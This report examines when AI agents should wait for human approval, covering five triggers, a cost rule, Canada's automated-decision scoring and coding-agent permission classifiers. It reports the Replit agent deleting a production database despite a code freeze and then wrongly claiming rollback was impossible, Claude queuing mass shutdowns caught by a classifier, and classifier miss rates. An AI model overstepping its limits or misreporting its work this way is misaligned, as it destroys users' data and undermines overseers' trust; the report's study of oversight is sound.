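# When AI agents must stop for a human: irreversibility, harm to third parties, novelty, value conflict and legal effect as triggers for oversight

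## What an intervention threshold is, and the five criteria

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal using tools such as databases, browsers and payment systems. A tax office might use one to clear a backlog of address changes, and a company might let one order supplies. The operator must decide which steps the agent may take alone and which must wait for a person. The intervention threshold is the point at which the agent must stop and wait for a person to decide.

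Five criteria can help set that threshold: irreversibility (can anyone undo the action?), consequence transfer (would a mistake harm an outsider?), distributional novelty (is the case unlike those in the system's training and tests?), value conflict (do two legitimate aims require different actions?) and legal significance (does the action change someone's legal position?). The criteria measure different kinds of things, and a single action can meet several of them.

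### From advice to action

Agentic AI has no legal definition, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, a law firm's summary of work by the UK's data protection regulator. The regulator suggests defining it as a system that joins large language models to other tools and can probably handle various inputs, plan, reason, act and learn. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", terms that people often use interchangeably. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, while agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that split up a task and work on it over longer periods. The distinction is secondary for an intervention threshold because either kind of system can send a payment.

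AI agents differ from older decision software in that they can carry out a decision as well as recommend one. Older software might score a benefit claim and recommend refusal, and an official would then read the recommendation and enter the refusal in the case system. The official might do this carelessly, but nothing happened to the claimant until a person acted. An agent with write access to the same system can read the claim, compare it with tax records, change the file and send the letter. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) puts it, such a system "does not merely describe an action but takes it". Older software left a pause between advice and effect without anyone having to design it, but someone has to build that pause into an agent.

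A user who gives an agent a broad instruction at the start has not made every decision the agent later acts on. Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to an EU discussion forum, imagines a user who tells an agent to handle the inbox for a week. Most of the work is sorting and drafting, but the agent also answers an urgent message with a reply that commits the user to a meeting or a financial arrangement. The user authorised the task but did not decide to make that commitment.

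In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, the company's researchers were already proposing user approval as a safeguard. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an assistant whose user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. To prevent this sort of failure, the paper proposes that users authorise any decision too important to get wrong, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction. It also warns that users with many requests to approve must approve each one quickly, which turns approval into a rubber stamp. The paper leaves open how to decide which interactions need approval and whether forming a legal contract should always require it.

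OpenAI later told users of its agent that ChatGPT asks permission before "actions of consequence". In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) object that this treats the user as the responsible party. The phrase also doesn't specify whose consequences count. A user can judge how a purchase will affect his own bank balance much better than he can judge how a deleted record will affect someone else.

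### Where a person can enter

A person can intervene before, during or after an action. In this report, "human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means that a person monitors the system and can stop it, but the system otherwise proceeds. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, uses the first term more loosely, for any design that builds human oversight, intervention or collaboration into a system at strategic points. The narrow sense suits a threshold better because it separates a system that waits for approval from one that does not.

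Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give public-sector versions of both. At their "Approver" level, an agent prepares a complete case file and waits for an official's sign-off before it writes to the record. At their "Observer" level, automated compliance checks run from end to end and a supervisor looks at the exceptions the system flags. This monitoring helps only if the supervisor has time to react. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automation in software security, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, a person cannot approve each action.

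After the action, people can audit, correct and compensate. Shavit and colleagues suggested that the agent's operator give users a ledger of everything the agent has done, which slows the work far less than approval does. They added the condition that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

Putting a threshold into practice requires a trigger and an approval gate. A trigger is a measurable condition, such as "the payment exceeds $500", that sends an action to a person when it is met. An approval gate is a technical block that holds the action until the person approves it. Without a gate, a trigger only produces a notification, and the agent may have finished by the time anyone reads it. Triggers can result in misses, which are harmful actions that no trigger caught, and false alarms, which are harmless actions sent to a person.

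Safin and Balta also distinguish checkpoints from escalations. A checkpoint stops the workflow at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced. In an escalation, the agent stops itself because its confidence is low or the inputs contradict each other. Escalation saves reviewers' time, but it depends on the agent recognising its own limits. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists the assumption that a system will do so among the flawed assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system may register high uncertainty and still continue if nobody has given it an explicit way to hand over to a human.

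### When review pays

Review takes staff time and delays the result, so a threshold that sends everything to a person wastes the agent. A simple rule captures the trade: ask a person if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the loss that nobody can recover, and c the cost of review and delay. The rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, it is c plus the loss from errors that slip past the reviewer, p × (1 − d) × L. Review is the cheaper course when c is smaller than the difference, which is p × d × L.

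Suppose an agent is about to make a payment decision that has a 1% chance of being wrong. A wrong decision would permanently lose $2,000, a reviewer would catch 60% of such errors, and review costs $8. Review would then prevent an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $12, which exceeds $8, so the agent should ask. If the reviewer caught fewer than 40% of the errors, review would cost more than it saved. That can easily happen, because d, the share of errors caught, falls when requests pile up and when reviewers succumb to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

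The closest published rule to this one is in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026). In its model, an agent should escalate whenever its chance of being correct is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of the human labour and L is the cost of an error. With the invented numbers, that threshold is 99.6%. The formula has no term for errors the reviewer misses, which is equivalent to setting d at 1. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the threshold falls to about 99.3%, because escalating prevents fewer of them.

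Whatever numbers are used, the sum assumes that the reviewer never turns a correct action into a wrong one, and it treats actions one at a time, although agents work in sequences. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 18%. Approving every step may not help. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* points out that someone can read a log of 47 approved operations and still not know where they lead. In the case it discusses, an agent chose to delete and recreate a production environment, which resulted in a thirteen-hour outage. It therefore makes sense to apply the rule to the whole change the agent is about to make, where a reviewer can see all of it.

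A large p is a poor reason to add more review. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly should stay out of production until its makers have fixed it.

### What each criterion does to the sum

Irreversibility is how hard it is to undo an action's effects with the time and resources available. In a benefits office, a caseworker can amend an agent's pending case note in a minute, but reversing a final decision submitted by the agent takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. Safin and Balta stress that irreversibility is a property of the action and its tools, so a manager's approval authorises the submission but doesn't make it any easier to undo.

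Irreversibility raises L in the rule. If the office can recover 90% of the $2,000, the remaining loss is $200, the sum falls to $1.20, and the agent should go ahead without asking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility above its other criteria because a reversible error leaves only the cost of correcting it. But recovery has to reach the person in time. If an office wrongly stops a benefit and later pays the arrears, they are of limited use to a tenant who has already lost the flat.

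The sum leaves out a further loss. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, draws on work by the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping a decision open has value when new information may still arrive. An irreversible act destroys that value even if it looks right on today's evidence. A calculation that treats the choice as now or never will therefore favor acting too early. For an agent, this suggests that L should include the value of what the office might have learned by waiting a day.

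Consequence transfer means that the harm from an error falls on someone who neither instructed the agent nor agreed to the risk. It is not an established legal or technical term; economists would call the harm an externality. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a government example from 2016 to 2019 that predates today's agents, welfare recipients bore the harm. The scheme compared tax data with the income recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that prioritized volume over accuracy.

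When part of a loss is transferred to someone else, the operator may leave that part out of L. In the original payment, nobody can recover any of the $2,000, but suppose the operator bears only 10% of it. An operator who counts only that share also arrives at $1.20 and skips the review. This is the same result as in the recoverable case, but here a stranger bears the other $1,800. L should therefore include the loss to everyone. Shavit and colleagues approached the same problem through liability, writing that at least one human or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. That would put the missing $1,800 back into somebody's calculation, provided the victim can find out what happened and make a claim.

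Distributional novelty means that the input or situation differs from those developers used to train or test the system. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare eligibility system that encounters income records that contradict the declared income, or undocumented hardship. Even if its designers measured a 1% error rate on ordinary claims, that rate may not hold for a claim like this, so p is unknown.

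An agent's own estimate of its error rate, p, is a weak substitute for evidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions from real datasets, including loan approvals, hotel cancellations and toxic comments. Each model first predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act or escalate. From those choices they inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy, which was too high in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Most of the models were small, and stronger systems may do better. But whether the estimate was too high or too low varied by model and task, so no general discount would correct it. When p is unknown, the rule still shows how low it would have to be to justify skipping review. With the invented numbers, that is below about 0.67%. An office without evidence that the agent's error rate is that low on this kind of case should have a human review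 the decision.

In a value conflict, two legitimate aims require different actions and no rule ranks them. For example, a housing agent has one free flat and two families, one that has waited longer and one in more urgent need, and the council has never said which comes first. Li draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty and equivocality, which applies here. More data helps with uncertainty, where information is missing, but it doesn't resolve equivocality, where people have the same information and disagree about what it means.

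A value conflict leaves the rule without an agreed measure of L. If the loss from a wrong allocation is $500 under one aim and $5,000 under the other, the sum gives $3 or $30, while review costs $8. Whoever enters the figure has therefore already chosen between the aims. p and d also lose some of their meaning, since there is no agreed correct allocation to check against. The case for human review then rests less on accuracy than on authority, because someone with the standing to choose between the aims should do so and give reasons.

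Legal significance means that the action changes a person's rights, duties or legal position, or affects them to a similar degree. Revoking a taxi licence meets this criterion, but reminding the driver of a renewal date does not. Where the law reserves a decision for a human being, a calculation that comes to $1.20 does not justify letting an agent make it. Li observes that a task can be trivial to compute and still require a named person to answer for it. The EDPS checklist proposes that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects, such as the withdrawal of funds, but it is a self-assessment tool and creates no such duty.

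### How the list compares with others

No government or standards body appears to have published a rule that uses all five criteria. Researchers have drawn up lists for related purposes, but these only partly overlap with the five criteria.

| Criterion | Li | *Builder, Defender, Breaker* | Valente |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Consequential irreversibility | Reversibility | Reversibility |
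| Consequence transfer | No counterpart | Severity of harm, whoever bears it | Size of the effect on the user's own interests |
| Distributional novelty | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Value conflict | Norms too vague or contested to apply themselves | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Legal significance | A named person must answer for the result | No counterpart | Legal filings and binding contracts stay with the user |

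Irreversibility is the only criterion on every list. Sato includes a trigger related to novelty, an agent's declaration of uncertainty, among the events that call in a human, along with jurisdictional conflicts and observed violations of law. Sato's document is an individual proposal for an internet standard, and no standards body has adopted it.

Li and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* both include a factor that the five criteria lack, the presence of an adversary who shapes the system's inputs. A forged document made to look like a thousand genuine ones would not seem novel, so a threshold based on the five criteria alone could let it through whenever the action seems easy to reverse.

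## How Canada scores reversibility before deployment

Before an automated system handles its first case, Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement the system needs. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers add up to a score that puts the system at one of four levels. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The questionnaire covers reversibility, but reversibility counts for much less than older descriptions of the levels suggest.

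The directive took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, maintains the directive and the questionnaire.

### Which systems need an assessment

Canada requires an assessment for systems that make or support an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one made by an authorised official, under legal powers, that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also apply to systems that score an applicant, summarise a file for an officer or make one decision in a series that leads to the final one.

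About 97 federal institutions must comply with the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency's own legislation excludes it, so the directive would not cover a tax agent like the one in the previous section. Systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 are also exempt unless a department significantly modifies them.

The guide also leaves out routine clerical work, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, and the routine application of clear legal criteria, such as limiting a programme to people aged 18 or over. The reasoning is that neither replaces human judgment. But an age rule can still produce a wrongful refusal if the birth date on file is wrong, and the directive would not require anyone to look at the refusal.

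### How the answers become a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, divides them into six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automation, groups the programme serves |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it |
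| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, income, reversibility, duration |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The department adds up its points and divides them by 169. A result of up to 25% means Level I, 26% to 50% means Level II, 51% to 75% means Level III, and anything higher means Level IV.

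The guide gives a maximum score for the impact area, which includes reversibility and duration, but no separate weight for either. Impact questions are worth at most 2.6 points on average. If reversibility were worth that much, changing the answer from the best to the worst would raise the score by about 1.5 percentage points, which would rarely move a system to a different level.

Even if the weight is much larger, the impact area's maximum score limits its effect. A department that gives the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions scores 52 points, or 31% of the total, which puts the system at Level II. Level III, where a human has to make the final decision, requires about 86 points, so at least 34 must come from the other areas. A system that makes irreversible decisions will probably get some of those points, for example because it uses personal data, but irreversibility alone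 can't raise it to Level III. Questions about data can also add more to the score than questions about impact.

The department then answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. These cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the points (62 or more).

This deduction can remove the requirement for a human decision. A system with a risk score of 98 (58%) is at Level III, but 62 mitigation points lower the score to 83.3 (49%), which is Level II. The same deduction moves any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II. Some of the measures that earn mitigation points, such as a good appeals process, make errors easier to correct. Others, such as a privacy assessment, are worth having but don't help a person whose benefit the system has wrongly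 stopped.

Departments that don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. A department that has never studied whether its decisions can be undone therefore scores lower than one that has found they can't. This rule conflicts with the reasoning about novelty in the previous section, where an unknown error rate was a reason to ask a human.

### What each level requires

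The level determines which safeguards in Appendix C of the directive apply. The government last amended the directive on June 24, 2025, after its fourth review. The table below combines the current score bands with the requirements in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft released for comment before the amendment. The final version numbers some sections differently, so some wording may differ too.

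| Level | Score | Expected impact | Final decision | Outside experts | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | The system may decide | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | The system may decide | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | A human must decide | At least one | Deputy head, the department's top official |
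| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A human must decide | At least two | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV predates the fourth review. The previous directive also required "specific human intervention points" during the process. The draft replaced these with "clearly defined human involvement", which is looser, since an engineer can build a gate at a specific point in a workflow. But the draft specified that someone must review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and must be able to override them.

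At Levels I and II, the old text allowed decisions without direct human involvement. The draft still allowed them but added that humans take part in quality assurance and can override the system. This is a human on the loop, although a rather distant one. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the presentation that accompanied the draft, also mentions notifying staff when the system produces undesirable outputs, but the draft text does not. Without a notification, someone has to come across the error before they can override it.

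The human role changes substantially between Levels II and III. At Level II, a department may let a system refuse an application without a person seeing it, which Level III prohibits. From Level III to Level IV, the human role stays the same and only the outside checks become stricter.

### Why the description of the levels changed

Before the fourth review, the government described the levels mainly in terms of reversibility and duration. A May 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* ranked them from "reversible and brief" at the bottom to "irreversible and perpetual" at the top. The current guide also lists the context in which the system operates and the risk associated with its data.

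The secretariat proposed the new wording in November 2024, saying it would make the level descriptions "more accurately reflect the assessment areas" in the questionnaire. The scoring supports this explanation. In the 2024 version, the impact area was worth 42 of 126 points and the data area 44, so a system's level never depended on reversibility and duration alone, and the old wording overstated their influence.

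The secretariat changed the description to fit the score, and the impact area's share of the total fell from 33% to 31%. It could instead have changed the score to fit the description, for example by putting every system with irreversible effects at Level III or above, whatever its other answers.

The review also lengthened the questionnaire from 51 risk questions to 65 and from 34 mitigation questions to 41. One proposed question is how serious the impact would be on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. This matters for systems that sort cases, because a person whose file never reaches an officer may not know anything went wrong.

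Another proposal required departments to record client complaints, unexpected impacts and every case in which a human overrides the system, and to correct the problems these reveal. A record of overrides would give a department some evidence about its reviewers, but it would be hard to interpret on its own because few overrides could mean either that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

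### Scores from immigration and employment insurance

For example, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, assessed a system for process optimisation and workflow automation (IRCC, 2023). The system's risk score was 52 and its mitigation score was 35, which put it at Level II. IRCC said it may not disclose the rules to the public, to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

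The system's risk score of 52 out of 126 was 41% on the scale used before the 2025 amendment. Its mitigation score was 76% of the 46 points available, and the deduction required 80%. Two more mitigation points would have lowered the risk score to about 44, or 35%, without changing the level. The system would have needed about 12 more risk points to reach Level III.

At Level II, the directive did not require an officer to make the final decision. Because the directive sets a minimum, the department could involve an officer anyway, and could later stop doing so without breaking the rule on human involvement.

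A score from the Employment Insurance programme, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, shows how hard the points are to compare. Staff may have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning project to reduce the backlog of recalculations. Another assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a tool that prioritises the recalculations most likely to change a claimant's benefit. It gives the tool 27 points and places it at Level II, the same level as the immigration system, which had almost twice as many points.

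On the 126-point scale, 27 points would be 21%, or Level I. Level II would require a maximum of about 105 or less, so the department probably used a different version of the questionnaire. A reader who saw only the points could therefore put the tool at the wrong level. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has studied the Canadian questionnaire, argued that scores from such assessment tools can create risks when people misread them, especially if documentation is poor.

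If the prioritisation tool mistakenly puts a claim near the bottom of the queue, the decision is technically reversible, since staff can move the claim up and pay any money owed. But the money may come too late, as with the benefit arrears in the previous section. Level II does not require a person to approve the order of the queue.

### Who checks the score

Departments answer the questions about their own systems, and they have reasons to prefer a low score. A higher level requires more outside experts, approval from more senior officials and, from Level III, staff to make every final decision. Many of the answers call for judgment, so an official who believes in the project may honestly rate an impact as "moderate" when a claimant would rate it as high. The person who bears the harm has no part in the scoring, although a department can earn mitigation points by consulting people outside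 it.

Peer review is the main outside check, and the fourth review proposed strengthening it by having the experts examine the assessment itself as well as the system. But Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to score at Level I also avoids the experts who might have caught the error. On the current scale, a system with 42 points is at Level I and one with 44 is at Level II, so one or two different answers can determine whether an outside expert looks at it.

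Publication is a further check, since anyone can read an assessment and dispute the answers, but it has limits. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* links to assessments for some of the department's tools, but a missing assessment is not necessarily a breach, because the tool may predate the directive or fall outside its scope. To judge whether it is a breach, an outsider would need to know when the department built the tool and what it does.

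The government has acknowledged some of these problems. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. The fourth review made it an explicit goal to "increase and verify" compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication. The same official would approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the secretariat before the system goes live. The secretariat would publish an annual overview.

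At least part of this survived into the final version. The old directive had only one reporting requirement, and the current guide refers to a second, with the same number the draft gave to the compliance summary. The new duty makes a senior official answerable for the assessment, which should discourage careless answers, but that official is also responsible for the programme that wants to use the system. The summary would amount to independent verification only if the secretariat examined the answers itself or paid someone else to.

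AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The group takes nuclear power and aviation as its models. The questionnaire treats a system as low-risk unless its answers add up to enough points, whereas a safety case would require the department to show that the system is safe before using it. That would be a heavy burden for a tool that sorts a queue, but more reasonable for one that refuses visas.

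### One level for a whole workflow

The scope guide lists generative AI and robotic process automation among the technologies that can fall under the directive, but it does not mention AI agents. Agents would still be covered, because the directive applies to systems that assist or replace human judgment in administrative decisions. They would be harder to score than the immigration and Employment Insurance tools discussed above, which have fairly fixed jobs. An agent may do many different tasks in an afternoon, and the department would have to describe all of them with one set of answers.

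An agent in a benefits office might update addresses, send reminders and close claims when the claimant hasn't replied within 30 days. Mistakes in the first two tasks are easy to correct. Closing a claim may cost someone weeks of income, and if they miss the appeal deadline, they may never get it back. If the department answers the assessment questions with the agent's typical work in mind and arrives at 70 points, or 41%, the agent is at Level II and is allowed to close claims without asking anyone. Every wrongful closure would then be a miss, as the previous section uses the term.

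The department could instead base its answers on the agent's most harmful step. If that brought the agent to Level III, a human would have to make the final decision in every case it handled. Most of these reviews would be unnecessary, and they would leave less time for the closures that need attention. Assessing the closures as a separate system would be better. But because the impact area's points are limited, even the worst possible impact answers would bring the closures to Level III only if the other areas added enough points.

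The effect of requiring a human to make the final decision also depends on which decision counts as final. If the agent gathers the evidence, leaves out a letter it considers irrelevant and recommends closing the case, the official who signs may be confirming a choice the agent made earlier. The draft's requirement for human involvement during the process could address this if the department involves a person before the step that settles the outcome.

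Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. By then they know which tools the agent can use, but not every order in which it will use them or every kind of case it will handle. The secretariat advises more frequent reviews when a system processes high volumes, affects many people or works in a fast-changing environment. These reviews can catch a pattern of errors but can't stop a particular closure. To do that, the department would need to require approval before the agent acts, which it can do at any level.

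Departments must also update the assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. For an agent, this should include new permissions. If an agent that could only read claims last month can now close them, its errors have different consequences even though the model is the same. A change of model is harder to classify. The scope guide treats an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities as a significant modification, but not retraining that leaves those capabilities largely unchanged. A department that rents its model from an outside company may not know which kind of change the company has made.

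## How coding agents judge whether an action can be undone

A coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, needs each action judged as it comes up, whereas Canada's questionnaire scores a whole system before it handles its first case. Within a few minutes, the agent may read one file, edit another, delete a folder and change a live database, and only some of those steps are easy to undo. Coding is also the setting with the best data on approving single actions, though much of it comes from Anthropic, which was measuring its own coding agent, Claude Code.

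### From permission prompts to a classifier

Claude Code originally stopped by default before running a command or changing a file, showed the user the proposed action and waited for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts. But the August post also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which describe a whole change rather than one command within it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

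Auto mode hands most of these decisions to software. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Each action takes one of three routes:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, for example one that allows code formatters.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because version control keeps the earlier versions and the user can review the changes later.
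3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action. This includes most terminal commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material more carefully. More than twenty default rules define what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside the company and overwriting a project's history. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't affect the result.

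When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, usually without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental interface for supervising agents that sorts actions more directly by reversibility. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe" because it can open a menu or submit a payment, so a language model decides whether to ask for approval. The model may give different answers to the same case. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, runs its own classifier on the same case repeatedly and treats a split, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that the policy is unclear.

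### What the classifier misses

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded what an employee had authorised | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

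The second stage removes most false alarms but misses more of the actions it should catch. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but it is based on only about nine misses out of 52, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognized that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user wrote "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes. The classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history, an error that a better test of reversibility would not have prevented.

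Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside stress test with a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because edits inside the project never reach the classifier. Restoring an edited deployment script from version control doesn't undo what the script did when someone ran it.

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how well human reviewers do. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, human testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. With the payment figures from the first section, catching 13.6% of errors prevents an expected loss of $2.72, less than the $8 cost of the review, while catching 89% prevents $17.80. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and clearly dangerous commands are easier for a classifier to catch than the ambiguous ones among the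 52.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each from 0, for a fully reversible action on local files, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database would score roughly 7. Harm that scored 7 or above and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the users or their work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

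### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tried to estimate how often agents take irreversible actions. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, from the service other companies use to build on Claude. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and judged whether the action looked reversible and whether a person seemed to be involved.

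By this measure, 0.8% of the calls in the sample (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This is a looser test than requiring approval before each action. Claude sometimes detected human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. A human appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest.

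The 0.8% figure is reassuring about the typical call but less informative about the typical job. If an agent edits files 200 times and then emails a customer, only 0.5% of its 201 calls are irreversible, but the job still ends with an action nobody can undo. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to correct. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated.

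Counting tools gives a very different figure from counting calls. In the preprint *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), from a small lab in Singapore, labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, which counts calls, because agents can use harmless tools far more often than dangerous ones. But the labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, his ratings matched the draft labels in only 75 cases and were stricter in 67. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen an action's effects and who could repair them.

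### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data.

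The agent then gave Lemkin wrong information about the damage. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he later posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, while the engineer Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and performed the rollback. Both say he got the data back. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident database entry, mentions permanent data loss, but its text is AI-generated and conflicts with Lemkin's posts. The evidence that the agent was wrong comes mainly from Lemkin himself.

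An agent that overestimates the damage can make it worse. If Lemkin had believed the message, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand, or waited until the stored versions expired. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent also rated the event 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes and attributed it to panic. Neither statement was evidence about the state of the backups. The backup system could have shown which versions still existed, and a trial restore would have shown whether they worked.

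The code freeze and the requirement to show changes were only text in the agent's instructions. A technical gate would have blocked the agent from deleting the database until Lemkin approved. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced technical safeguards, including separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a planning-only mode.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a near miss in which the classifier, a check outside the agent, flagged Claude's commands before they ran. During a long internal session, Claude had tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. A training job can often restart from its last saved state, but the computing done since then is lost. Anthropic is the only source for this account,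 which it published to explain why users should trust auto mode.

### What it takes to undo an action

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state: that state was recorded in full, the person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Whether an action can be undone depends on circumstances outside the command. A deletion that an office can reverse on Monday may be permanent by Friday if the backup expires on Thursday. Its effects may also become permanent within minutes if another system reads the empty database and cancels everyone's orders. An agent that sees only the delete command, or a label attached to it, can't tell whether the deletion is reversible. It needs current information about the backups, its own permissions and who or what else uses the data.

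Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Labelling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would therefore sometimes be wrong.

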